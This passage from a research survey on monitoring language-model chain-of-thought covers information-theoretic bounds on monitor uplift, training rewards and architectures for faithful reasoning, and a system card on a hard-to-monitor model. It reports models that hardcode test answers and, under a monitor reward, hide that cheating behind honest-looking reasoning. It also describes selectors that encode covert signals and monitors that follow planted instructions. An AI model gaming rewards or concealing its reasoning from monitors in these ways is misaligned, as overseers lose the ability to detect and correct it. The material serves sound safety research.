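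Neither term can be negative. If the uplift is positive, then I(Y;Z|X) is positive, so I(O;Z|X) is positive too. Uplift therefore requires information between the reasoning and the output, but this information doesn't guarantee uplift, because all of it may be in the second term.

For example, suppose the output is the results of two independent, fair coin flips, the reasoning reveals only the first result, and Y is the second. Reading the reasoning narrows four equally likely outputs to two, which reduces a monitor's uncertainty from two bits to one, so I(O;Z|X) is one bit. But the second coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails, so I(Y;Z|X) and the uplift are both zero. Similarly, a coding agent could describe its sorting algorithm in detail without mentioning that the program will also delete a file.

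This qualifies earlier work by Emmons and colleagues, who found that monitoring works better on tasks that a model can't do without written reasoning. If a model needs its chain of thought to get the answer, the reasoning and the answer must share information, but that information may not be about the property the monitor is meant to detect.

Although Y is a property of the output, reading the reasoning can help a monitor determine it. An ideal monitor that sees the output does at least as well as one that sees only the reasoning, but real monitors have limited ability, and "I'll hardcode the expected answers" is easier to recognise than the same trick in a long program. Reasoning is less helpful when the property depends on small details. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a program that runs out of stack memory because of an implementation choice the model made after it had finished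 reasoning.

### Why real monitors fall short

A real monitor has to estimate what the model will do, and then judge whether that output has the property. Let π be the model's true distribution over outputs and q the monitor's estimate of it. Let g be the correct judgement of whether an output has the property and v the monitor's judgement. Anwar and colleagues prove that the monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most

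√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

The information gap is the average KL divergence from π to q, and the elicitation error is the average KL divergence from g to v. Suppose the reasoning includes "we only need to handle these two cases". If a monitor predicts a general program, it has misinterpreted the plan, which is an information gap. If it correctly predicts the program but doesn't count stored answers as cheating, it has an elicitation error.

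A model that monitors its own reasoning can use its own output probabilities, so q equals π and the information gap disappears. The elicitation error remains, because the model can still misjudge whether its output counts as cheating. Anwar and colleagues think this explains a result by Stickland and Korbak, in which a model trained to write obscure reasoning was its own best monitor. But the theorem applies only if the monitor uses those probabilities, for example by letting the model continue from its reasoning and then judging what it writes. Asking a copy of the model whether the reasoning looks honest doesn't guarantee that it uses them.

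Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, citing monitors that accepted misleading justifications or followed instructions planted in the text.

### Monitorability and faithfulness

These theorems are about predicting the output, not what caused it. For example, the earlier argument for Denmark is perfectly monitorable if Y is whether the answer will be Denmark, but it is unfaithful about the cause because it left out the professor's hint.

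Redefining Y as "the hint caused the answer" doesn't help. Two runs could have the same prompt and answer but different causes, so this Y no longer depends only on X and O, and the equation that splits up the information can fail.

Reasoning can be faithful without carrying any information about the output. A model could always answer "Sweden" to the *Persona* question but go through the director on only half its runs, and always report truthfully which route it took. The answer never varies, so I(O;Z|X) is zero, but the reasoning still reveals the route, and the uplift for that property is 0.5. The claim that uplift requires information about the output therefore fails, but the bound δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X)) still holds because its proof doesn't use the assumption about Y.

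Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether their framework applies to properties of the computation or of the model itself.

### A reward for informative reasoning

Training can change uplift by changing how a model writes its reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If developers add points when a monitor finds no sign of cheating, the model may learn to cheat while writing reasoning that looks honest. Anwar and colleagues instead reward I(O;Z|X), which doesn't require labeling outputs as honest or dishonest.

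For each prompt x, the model writes 16 chains of thought, each followed by an output. The estimate for output oᵢ compares its probability after its own chain, zᵢ, with its average probability after all 16:

Îᵢ = log π(oᵢ|zᵢ,x) − log[(1/16) Σₖ π(oᵢ|zₖ,x)]

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.05 after each of the 15 others, the average is about 0.097 and the estimate is ln(0.8/0.097), or 2.1 nats. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after every chain, the estimate is zero. On average, the estimate can't exceed either the true mutual information or ln 16, which is about 2.8 nats. Anwar and colleagues divide the estimate by the length of the output, multiply it by a constant, cap it, and add it to the other rewards.

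The reward counts all information about the output equally, so in the coin example the model would get a higher reward for revealing the first coin even if the monitor needed the second. Anwar and colleagues prove a partial guarantee. If training only adds to the reasoning, and this increases I(O;Z|X), then an ideal monitor becomes less uncertain about at least one yes-or-no property of the output and no more uncertain about any other. But real training can also remove information from the reasoning, and the monitor may become less uncertain only about a property that nobody cares about.

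### The coding and mathematics experiments

Anwar and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, in settings where cheating could earn task reward. In the coding tasks, the model received two tests and earned the task reward for passing them, while a third, hidden test checked whether the program worked in general. They first fine-tuned the model on some examples of cheating so that it would try this approach. In the mathematics tasks, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer, and the prompt included a hint that negative answers earned more.

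Another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, acting as the monitor, read the prompt and the reasoning and decided whether the model was cheating. In the table, the model receives the "monitor reward" when the monitor finds no cheating and the "label reward" when the monitor's verdict is correct. Checking the verdict requires the true labels. The last row shows training with a reward the model can't get by cheating. All figures are averages over three runs at the end of training.

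| Training reward | Coding: monitor accuracy | Coding: cheating | Coding: correct | Maths: monitor accuracy | Maths: cheating | Maths: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 92.5% | 95.7% | 3.3% | 31.9% | 99.1% | 0.6% |
| Task + monitor | 28.5% | 72.0% | 25.4% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 1.4% |
| Task + monitor + information | 88.9% | 11.9% | 71.2% | 94.3% | 1.3% | 19.0% |
| Task + monitor + label | 94.4% | 5.5% | 79.3% | 94.4% | 0.7% | 25.6% |
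| Correct solutions only | 92.1% | 7.0% | 78.3% | 90.2% | 2.6% | 23.6% |

With only the task reward, the coding model cheated on almost every problem, and its written reasoning usually described the cheating. Adding the monitor reward made it hide the cheating. In one example, the task was to remove nested groups from a list. The model's reasoning described a sensible general method, but its program only returned stored answers for the two visible tests, and the monitor approved it.

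In mathematics, the model's reasoning became misleading even without the monitor reward. The model wrote ordinary-looking working and then gave a negative answer. This may simply be because the task reward depended only on the answer, so it did not push the model to change its working.

The information reward greatly reduced cheating in both settings. A model that cheats openly loses the monitor reward, and one whose output has little to do with its reasoning loses the information reward, but an honest solution can earn both. However, the model solved fewer problems than it did with the label reward or with a reward for correct solutions only.

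The monitor's accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rate of cheating differs so much between rows. With the information reward, the coding model cheated 11.9% of the time, so a monitor that always answered "honest" would have been right 88.1% of the time. The actual monitor was right 88.9% of the time. In mathematics, always answering "honest" would have been right 98.7% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the actual monitor. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore comes from the model cheating less, and doesn't show that a monitor can detect the remaining cheating from the reasoning.

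The information estimates don't track monitorability closely either. In coding, the estimate was 0.002 nats with the task reward, when the monitor was usually right, and 0.004 with the monitor reward, when it was usually wrong. If a model nearly always cheats and its reasoning shows this, the reasoning adds little information for an ideal monitor, which would already predict cheating, but it can still help a real monitor. In mathematics, some of the average estimates were negative, as low as −0.16. Mutual information can't be negative, so the number used in practice must differ from the quantity in the theorems. This could result from dividing by output length or from sampling at a temperature of 1.2, which makes the text more varied than the model's ordinary probabilities imply.

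Other models and monitors gave broadly similar results, with some exceptions. When Llama-3.1-8B was the mathematics monitor and its prompt described the exploit, two of the three runs with the monitor reward but no information reward stayed mostly honest. A version of DeepSeek-R1 needed more tuning and lost more accuracy on the mathematics problems. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model sometimes produced degenerate text that failed even the visible tests when Anwar and colleagues set the cap on the information reward too high.

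The method worked less well when a Qwen coding model had to translate mathematical statements into Lean 4, a formal language. The model earned the task reward whenever its translation compiled, so it could cheat by writing something trivial. With the information reward, it still cheated 25.8% of the time, and the monitor was right only 51.2% of the time.

### Ways to earn the reward without useful reasoning

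A model could earn the information reward by copying its output into its chain of thought. The output would then be very predictable from the chain of thought, and an ideal monitor could determine any property of it. But the monitor could learn just as much from the output alone, and it would learn nothing about how the model produced the output.

Anwar and colleagues found little sign of copying in coding, where the reasoning never contained the complete program. In mathematics, the reasoning contained the full answer in 76.1% of cases with the information reward and 83.7% with the reward for correct solutions only, because people and models normally state an answer at the end of their working. In the Lean tasks, copying rose from 0% to 53.0%. Much of this seems to be drafting, because the copied statement typically began just over halfway through the reasoning, and the model sometimes later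 corrected it. In all three settings, deleting the copied text changed the monitor's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

They also told a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, how the reward worked while training it on difficult science questions. When they told it in the prompt that the evaluator valued reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of chains that stated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. Anwar and colleagues report no meaningful difference in the information estimate, but it rose by about a quarter, from 0.051 to 0.064. A judge model labelled only about 1% of the attempts as deliberate gaming, which may understate the risk from repeating the answer.

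A more serious problem is reasoning that only the model can interpret. The estimate uses the model's own probabilities, so such reasoning can score well even if no monitor can interpret it. Anwar and colleagues tested this by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for solving simple equations while making a monitor predict that it would fail. The model learned to omit steps, and the monitor rejected almost every chain although the model solved nearly 60% of the equations. When the information reward was added, one of five runs returned to clear reasoning and three improved only partly. In the fifth, the monitor couldn't interpret the reasoning and the model failed at most of the equations, yet this run had the highest information estimate. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the reward with another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's, but they haven't tested this.

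### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. In intervention tests, the monitor has to determine whether a planted change, such as a hint, influenced the answer. In process tests, it has to identify the steps the model took on problems with few valid solutions. In outcome-property tests, it has to predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether a program cheats.

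Only the outcome-property tests clearly fit the theory above. The other two are closer to tests of faithfulness, although OpenAI treats all three as tests of monitorability. OpenAI's score counts both how many real cases the monitor catches and how many innocent ones it clears, so a monitor can't do well by labeling every case "honest".

Averaged over the tests, Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes this mainly to Astra writing shorter reasoning that often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also wrote empty or nearly empty chains more often. A chain that is always empty carries no information about the output, so it gives no uplift. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it persisted in tests of destructive actions and in a set of health questions. In these, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning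 left out the change and gave what looked like an independent justification.

Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. In two sets of tests this was a real improvement, because Astra's answers mentioned the planted information more often. In another, the monitors did better because Astra hid a violation less skilfully. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

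Astra can also solve longer problems than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that without written reasoning Astra solves half of the mathematics problems that take a human 30.9 minutes, while Sol solves half of those that take 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, and it did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

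Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra can conceal its reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. This suggests that the risk of evasion is mostly limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read activations as well as text. Anwar and colleagues prove that adding activations can't reduce an ideal monitor's accuracy, and can raise it by at most √(2 I(Y;A|X,Z)), where A is the activations. Y is still a property of the output, so the bound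 doesn't measure how well the activations would reveal the cause of an answer.

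## Designs that make the answer depend on the stated reasoning

When a language model writes its answer, it can read both the prompt and its own chain of thought, so the prompt can affect the answer by two routes. On the mediated route, the prompt shapes the reasoning, which determines the answer. On the direct route, the prompt affects the answer without going through the written reasoning. For example, if a professor's hint changes the answer from Sweden to Denmark while the chain of thought still supports Sweden, the hint has taken the direct route. Researchers have tried to close this route by changing models' training and by changing their architecture.

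### Three requirements

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) sets three requirements for a faithful chain of thought. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer.

- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty H(A|C) is low.
- **Completeness:** once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so I(P;A|C) is close to zero. This requirement is meant to rule out a shortcut.
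- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Jia and colleagues call the three logically independent, which is nearly true. The table shows four toy models that have to name the home country of the director of *Persona* (Sweden) or *La Strada* (Italy), with the two films equally likely.

| Toy model | What it does | H(A\|C) | I(P;A\|C) | Does editing the reasoning change the answer? |
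|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decorative | Gets the country from the title, writes the director's name, then ignores it | 0 | 0 | No |
| Guessing | Always writes "let me think" and picks one of the two countries at random | 1 bit | 0 | No |
| Hint-following | Writes the director's name and uses it, but silently answers Denmark in the half of cases where a professor suggests it | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes, if there is no hint |
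| Careless | Writes the director's name and uses it, but gives the other country 10% of the time | 0.47 bits | 0 | Yes |

No model in the table is sufficient but incomplete, because sufficiency implies completeness. I(P;A|C) is the part of the uncertainty H(A|C) that the prompt removes, so it cannot exceed H(A|C). If the reasoning fully determines the answer, H(A|C) is zero, so I(P;A|C) is also zero and the model is complete.

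The decorative model also shows that a model can satisfy completeness and still use a shortcut. It gets every answer directly from the prompt, but its reasoning always agrees with its answer, so the prompt adds no information about the answer once the reasoning is known. Detecting the shortcut requires editing the reasoning.

A model could meet all three requirements without explaining anything, by writing only "Sweden" as its chain of thought and copying that word into its answer. The requirements apply only to the step from the reasoning to the answer, not to how the model arrived at the reasoning.

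### Measuring the two routes

To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues give the chain of thought to a second language model and calculate how uncertain that model is about the answer. But the second model can be confident in an answer the original model didn't give. For example, if the chain of thought argues for Sweden, the second model may be sure of Sweden even though the original model answered Denmark.

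They measure completeness and necessity with two methods. The first uses attention, the operation by which one token position reads from earlier ones. To measure completeness, they stop the answer's positions from reading the prompt and calculate the KL divergence between the normal answer distribution and the new one. A large divergence suggests a direct route from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the chain of thought. To measure necessity, they do the same but stop the answer from reading the chain of thought instead.

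Even with this block, the professor's hint can influence the answer without appearing in the written reasoning. The chain-of-thought positions attend to the prompt, so their hidden states can carry the hint.

The second method uses gradients. For each token t, g_t measures how strongly a tiny change to the token's input vector would affect the model's loss on the answer. The prompt's share of the total, Σ g_t over the prompt divided by Σ g_t over all tokens, measures the direct route, and the chain of thought's share measures necessity. Since the words of the reasoning stay fixed, the prompt's share includes any influence that travels through hidden states. The shares of the prompt, the reasoning and the answer add up to 1, so a fall in one and a rise in another are largely the same evidence. A longer chain can also gain a larger share just because it has more tokens.

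Jia and colleagues checked the measures on two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, using difficult science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four judge models found that Qwen acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek in 54.3%. The sufficiency measure and the gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but the KL measure of necessity ranked it as less faithful. Another problem is that the KL measure of the direct route becomes erratic when the model is almost certain of its answer. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradient measures. This check is weak because even an uninformative measure would have an even chance of ranking two models correctly.

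### Training against the direct route

Jia and colleagues then tried to discourage the direct route during reinforcement learning. Anwar and colleagues added a reward for informative reasoning, whereas these methods keep the reward unchanged and alter only how the model's weights change after each round of attempts:

- **Update mask:** the answer positions cannot read the prompt while the training program calculates the update.
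- **Gradient mask:** the answer positions can read the prompt, but the update does not directly reinforce those connections.
- **CoT Gradient:** only the computation at chain-of-thought positions contributes directly to the weight changes.
- **FACT:** the training program adds a small disturbance to the model's representation of the prompt, chosen to be as harmful as possible, and the model learns to cope with it.

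All four designs let the model read the prompt when it writes real answers. They discourage the model from answering directly from the prompt, without relying on the stated reasoning, but don't prevent it.

In the first experiment, Gemma-3-1B solved multiplication and division problems after seeing a Stanford professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model reached about 75% accuracy, increasingly followed wrong guesses, and rarely wrote them in its reasoning. With each of the four methods, the guessed number appeared in the reasoning more often. CoT Gradient also clearly improved accuracy when the guess was wrong. Counting how often the number appears is a crude test, because reasoning that properly solves the problem will also contain the guessed number whenever the guess is right.

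A better test changed the number in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared how far each change moved the answer distribution. With ordinary training, the prompt increasingly dominated. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the reasoning had about as much influence as the prompt, or more.

In the second experiment, Gemma-3-4B repaired faulty programs and earned its reward by passing visible tests. Under every method it learned to store the expected answers in a lookup table, and it passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, its reasoning described a normal bug fix. After CoT Gradient, Update mask or FACT, the lookup table usually appeared in the reasoning too, which made the cheating much easier to catch. Gradient mask did not help. A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma gave similar results.

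The third experiment is the most encouraging because the training contained no hints. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on ordinary mathematics problems and then received wrong hints on 1,000 test problems. CoT Gradient matched the accuracy of ordinary training when there were no hints, and the two versions followed wrong hints about equally often. As training went on, the ordinary version became less likely to reveal that it had followed a hint. When the CoT Gradient version followed a hint, it reflected the hint at least implicitly about 90% of the time. Jia and colleagues did not test the two masks here because they needed too much compute at this scale.

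### Letting a program compute the answer

A stricter design withholds the prompt from the component that computes the answer. In Faithful CoT, a 2023 method, a language model translates the question into a program, and a solver, such as a Python interpreter, runs the program to produce the answer.

Let T be the translator and S the solver, so that C = T(P) and A = S(C). The solver is deterministic and receives only the program C, so the same program always gives the same answer. H(A|C) is therefore zero, and so is I(P;A|C), which can't exceed it. If someone replaces C with another program, C′, the answer becomes S(C′), so every edit that changes the program's output changes the answer. The second stage meets all three requirements, and there is no direct route from P to A.

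The guarantee about the second stage does not restrict how the first stage chooses answers. Let f be any rule for choosing answers, such as "repeat the professor's guess". A translator can follow this rule by writing a program that prints f(P). Then S(T(P)) = f(P) for every prompt P, and the second stage still meets all three requirements.

A misleading program would usually be less obvious than that. Suppose Anna has three boxes of 12 apples and gives away five, and a professor suggests she has 41 left. The correct program calculates 3 × 12 − 5 = 31. A model influenced by the hint could write 3 × 12 + 5, and the solver would return 41. A reader can see the wrong sign, which is an advantage over a hidden shortcut, but can't see that the professor's suggestion caused it.

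The guarantee also covers only the parts of the program that affect its output. The solver ignores comments, so a comment that wrongly describes a line as subtracting the apples doesn't change the answer. For the *Persona* question, the program needs Bergman's nationality, which the language model supplies. If the model writes that Bergman was Danish, the solver outputs Denmark.

### Letting only some of the words through

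Select-then-predict models have the same structure. A selector picks some words from the input, called the rationale, and passes only those words to a classifier. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2022) argue on philosophical and experimental grounds against treating the rationale as the explanation just because the classifier sees nothing else.

This design can fail if the selector encodes its own verdict in the text it selects. Suppose the task is to decide whether a film review is positive, and every review contains the word "the" and a full stop. The selector reads the whole review, decides, and then passes on only "the" if the review is positive and only the full stop if it is negative. The classifier learns this code. Its answer depends entirely on the selected text, but that text doesn't explain why the review is positive or negative.

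The proof is the same as for programs. For any rule f that sorts reviews into positive and negative, the selector can choose "the" when f gives positive and the full stop otherwise. The classifier can then reproduce f exactly from the selection. More classes need more distinguishable selections, but a long text provides plenty. If developers train the two parts together and reward only correct answers, the reward does not discourage such a code.

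Developers could train the classifier on whole reviews and freeze it before training the selector, so the two can't learn a shared code. But the selector could still pick "good" out of "not good", and the classifier would then give the wrong verdict with a convincing-looking reason.

### Coupling the reasoning to a verifier

If an outside program can check a claim, developers can use its verdict to train the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) had models write a rationale followed by a short claim that a verifier, such as a proof checker, could check. They added a probe that predicts the verifier's verdict from the model's average hidden state over the rationale. Unlike an ordinary probe, it is trained together with the model, so the model learns to encode the verdict in a form the probe can read.

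The training loss is:

L = L_LM + λ_claim L_claim + λ_cons L_cons

L_LM rewards the model for predicting its training text, L_claim for making the correct claim, and L_cons for hidden states that reveal the verdict. The two λs weight the added terms.

With the consistency loss, the hidden states encoded the verifier's verdicts well. In a Go experiment, a small model read positions with written commentary, and the verifier was KataGo, a strong Go program. The probe placed each player's chance of winning in the correct one of ten bands 81.1% of the time with the loss and 25.1% without it.

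In an experiment with the Lean proof checker, the probe identified valid proofs perfectly. Ananthula and Kumarappan then paired correct proofs with rationales that described a mistake, and faulty proofs with rationales that approved them. A probe over the rationale always matched the rationale's verdict, while a probe over the proof always matched the proof's actual validity. The rationale's hidden states therefore encoded what the rationale claimed, even when that claim was wrong.

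They also tested whether the model's claim depended on the rationale's hidden states in a simple synthetic task. Patching those states at the first layer changed the claim in 73–89% of cases after consistency training, compared with 31% without it.

The model's written explanations could still be wrong when its hidden states were right. In a coding experiment, the model had to make claims about short programs, such as how fast their running time grows. With the consistency loss, the hidden states matched the verifier's labels with a score of 98.6% averaged over 12 kinds of claim, against 28.6% without it. For a sorting program, the model's tagged claims correctly gave a running time that grows with the square of the list's length. But its written explanation was "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass", and it gave the running time for a single pass. In a follow-up with GPT-2, the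 hidden states matched the labels perfectly, but only about 18% of the explanations reviewed gave the right running time. Choosing at random among the three options would give 33%.

Ananthula and Kumarappan acknowledge a large caveat to this result. They deliberately trained the model on explanations that didn't match the code, so it wrote the kind of text it had learned to write. The experiment shows that a model can have accurate hidden states while writing false text, but it can't show how often this happens in normally trained models.

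They also raised the weight of the consistency loss from 1 to 10,000, but the explanations didn't improve. They argue that this loss has no gradient path to the words. That is not quite right, because the loss changes weights that the model also uses to write. But it doesn't favor true words over false ones. They recommend reinforcement learning that rewards the model for writing text that the verifier approves.

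Their paper also includes a design closer to Faithful CoT, in which an attention mask lets the claim's tokens attend to the explanation but not to the input. They write that this makes it structurally impossible to bypass the explanation. The mask does ensure that the input can affect the claim only through the explanation's positions, but the hidden states at those positions can carry information from the input that isn't in the explanation's words. A developer could prevent this by passing only the words to a fresh copy of the model. The claim would then have to follow from the text, as it does with a solver, but the text could still be a code or a rationalisation.

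### Building the explanation into the model

The consistency loss puts information in the hidden states but does not require the model to use it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model that calculates every output partly from labelled concepts. The researchers built the model at Guide Labs, and the evidence below is their own. The model's explanations are attribution scores for concepts and input tokens. These scores do not guarantee anything about reasons that the model writes in words.

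An attribution is faithful, by their definition, if it meets two conditions for a chosen set of interventions, such as hiding a word or turning off a concept:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within a tolerance ξ. If Δℓ is the actual change in the output's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) and Δℓ̂ is the predicted change, then |Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ.
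- **Validity:** the interventions produce states that the model has met, or has been prepared for, in training. If a researcher replaces a word with a symbol the model has never seen, the result may reflect its confusion over the symbol instead of the word's importance.

The tolerance matters, because any attribution passes if ξ is large enough.

Madsen and colleagues add three conditions for a model to be "inherently interpretable". The variables that receive the scores must take part in the computation, their human descriptions must be accurate, and together they must account for at least a stated fraction of each prediction. A score can correctly predict the effect of turning a variable off even if the variable's description is inaccurate. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender, so its label would mislead the reader.

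#### How Steerling-8B works

Most of the network is a transformer that fills in masked tokens, in blocks of 64. Before the final layer, it splits each hidden state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for more than 33,000 named concepts, u is a similar sum for about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own, and ε is the remainder. The final layer is linear, so each output's logit is the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε.

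Suppose the logit for "Sweden" is 10 and the concept "Scandinavian cinema" contributes 1.5 of that. If a researcher sets the concept to zero at this point and keeps everything else fixed, the logit falls to exactly 8.5. Agreement is therefore perfect (ξ = 0) for this kind of intervention.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because ε is defined as the remainder and so the equation would hold for any model and any list of concepts, even random ones. The researcher must also hold ε fixed, because if the model recalculated it, the new remainder would cancel the change. The concepts matter only as far as training makes the model rely on them. Madsen and colleagues encourage this reliance by labelling over a trillion tokens of training text with concepts, penalising the model for missing them, and randomly dropping parts of ε during training.

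The guarantee also covers only the last step. It could show that "Scandinavian cinema" raised the score for "Sweden", but not whether the earlier layers identified Bergman first.

For input tokens, training on masked text gives the model a familiar symbol for missing information, which helps with validity. Agreement is less certain, because the scores come from Integrated Gradients, one of the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues proved can do no better than guessing in the worst case. Integrated Gradients moves gradually from the mask's vector to the real token's vector. Training used only the two ends of this path, not the mixtures between them, although Madsen and colleagues say that the model was trained on states along it.

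#### The evidence

They track interpretability with four measures, none of which is the agreement error in their own definition. The closest is concept contribution, the share of the logit that comes from concepts, which was 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% after it learned to follow instructions. This measure includes unnamed concepts, which have no description fixed in advance, and it adds up the sizes of contributions while ignoring their signs. For example, if named concepts contribute +50, unnamed ones −48 and the remainder +8, the logit is 10 and most of it comes from the remainder, but the concept contribution is still 98/106, or 92%.

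There is better evidence that the concept names are sensible. In a pilot study of 34 concepts, people saw lists of words associated with a concept and rated possible names for it from 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and deliberately wrong alternatives 2.72 or less. The ratings support the names, but the study didn't test whether the model's internal variables carry only what the names describe.

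Madsen and colleagues also tested whether adding a concept's vector steers the text towards that concept. In the first version of the model, the concept's presence, judged from 0 to 2, averaged 1.07 with steering and 0.91 when they described the concept in the prompt instead. But the quality of the text was much lower with steering, at 0.97 against 1.59 with prompting, and about a third of the concepts never became active. Further training that included steering raised the scores to 1.25 for presence and 1.06 for quality. This steering acts on many layers, so the exact prediction for the last step doesn't apply to it.

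#### The cost in performance

The base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size. Madsen and colleagues describe this as within about 10% of the other models' average, and note that those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged about 45%. These comparisons can't isolate how much the concepts reduce performance, because the models also differ in their data and training.

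A fairer test compared smaller models with and without concepts, trained on the same data. Madsen and colleagues conclude from it that concepts make models slightly worse, by a fixed amount that does not grow with scale. But the fitted curves show loss falling faster with computing power when concepts are included. Madsen and colleagues think this is partly because the concept module is far too large for the smallest models, making up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million. That makes it hard to infer how much concepts would worsen a model with 8 billion parameters.

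They also tried removing ε from a model with roughly a billion parameters, so that its outputs came entirely from concepts. The model predicted text less well, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, fell from 36% to about 31%. They judged this loss too large and kept ε in Steerling-8B.

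## Checking explanations against an opponent who tries to mislead

A selector can signal its verdict with "the" or a full stop because the classifier has learned to trust it. One remedy is to assume that the sender may be trying to mislead. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and separately Babai, made this idea precise in the 1980s with interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, then accepts or rejects. A good verifier has two properties:

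- **Completeness:** an honest prover can get the verifier to accept any true claim.
- **Soundness:** the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a small probability s, whatever the prover says.

Soundness is the closest thing to a theorem that rules out misleading arguments. It prevents the verifier from accepting a false claim whatever strategy the prover uses, even if the prover knows exactly how the verifier works and has unlimited computing power. But it doesn't prevent an argument for a true claim from misleading the verifier in other ways.

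Verifiers often get soundness from random checks. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser who checks randomly chosen requirements of a conference schedule. If one of 20 requirements fails, each check finds it with probability 1/20. The organiser would need 59 independent checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, so checking all 20 would be quicker.

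Freivalds' check for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) is much more efficient. The verifier multiplies both sides of the claim AB = C by a random list of 0s and 1s and compares the results. A wrong product fails each check at least half the time, so it passes five independent checks with probability at most 1/32.

People also make mistakes when they check. Zhang and colleagues consider the chance, in each round, that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly. They prove that a true claim's chance of surviving is at least the product of these chances over all rounds. If the chance is 98% in each round, a true claim survives five rounds at least 90% of the time, but 20 rounds only at least 67% of the time. Their simulations used a second language model as the verifier, so they don't show how reliably people would check.

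### A helper and an adversary

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) adds an adversary to the select-then-predict design. One selector, Merlin, picks features of the input to lead the classifier, Arthur, to the correct class, while another, Morgana, picks features of the same input to lead Arthur to the wrong class. Arthur receives only the features, with no indication of which selector picked them, and can answer "don't know".

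Suppose Merlin sends "the" for positive film reviews and a full stop for negative ones. Morgana can send the full stop from a positive review, and Arthur will call the review negative. Arthur can avoid this by answering "don't know" to both signals, but then Merlin can't use them either. Merlin has to send words such as "superb", which Morgana will rarely find in a negative review.

The main theorem derives a guarantee about Merlin's features from two measured error rates. The completeness error, ε_c, is how often Arthur fails to give the correct class from Merlin's features. The soundness error, ε_s, is how often Morgana gets Arthur to give the wrong class. Each rate is for the class where it is higher, and "don't know" counts as an error only with Merlin.

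The guarantee concerns precision. If Merlin picks "superb" from a positive review, its precision is the share of all reviews containing "superb" that are positive. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that Merlin's average precision is at least

1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The other two quantities, α and κ, correct for ways a low soundness error can be misleading.

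Suppose ε_c = 0.05, ε_s = 0.02, α = 0.8, κ = 2 and B = 1. Then κε_s/α = 0.05, and precision is at least 0.95 − 0.05/1.00 = 0.90, or 90%. This bound and a further result imply that, with two equally common classes, Merlin's features carry on average at least 0.53 of the one bit needed to identify the class.

α is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's on inputs that contain one of Merlin's convincing features. If some negative reviews contain "superb" but Morgana often fails to find it, the soundness error will be too low, and dividing by α corrects for this. On small tables of data, Morgana can try everything, since there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven fields out of 14. For larger inputs, Wäldchen and colleagues argue that α should be reasonably high if Morgana's search method is at least as powerful as Merlin's.

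κ, the asymmetric feature correlation, measures whether features are crowded into a few inputs in one class but spread out in the other. In their example, one class has six pictures of a single fish and one picture of six fruits. The other class has six pictures of a single fruit and one picture of six fish, using the same fish and fruits. Each fish appears once in each class, so its precision is only 50%. Yet if Arthur treats fish as a sign of the first class and fruit as a sign of the second, it is right on six of the seven pictures in each class. Morgana can fool it only on the two crowded pictures.

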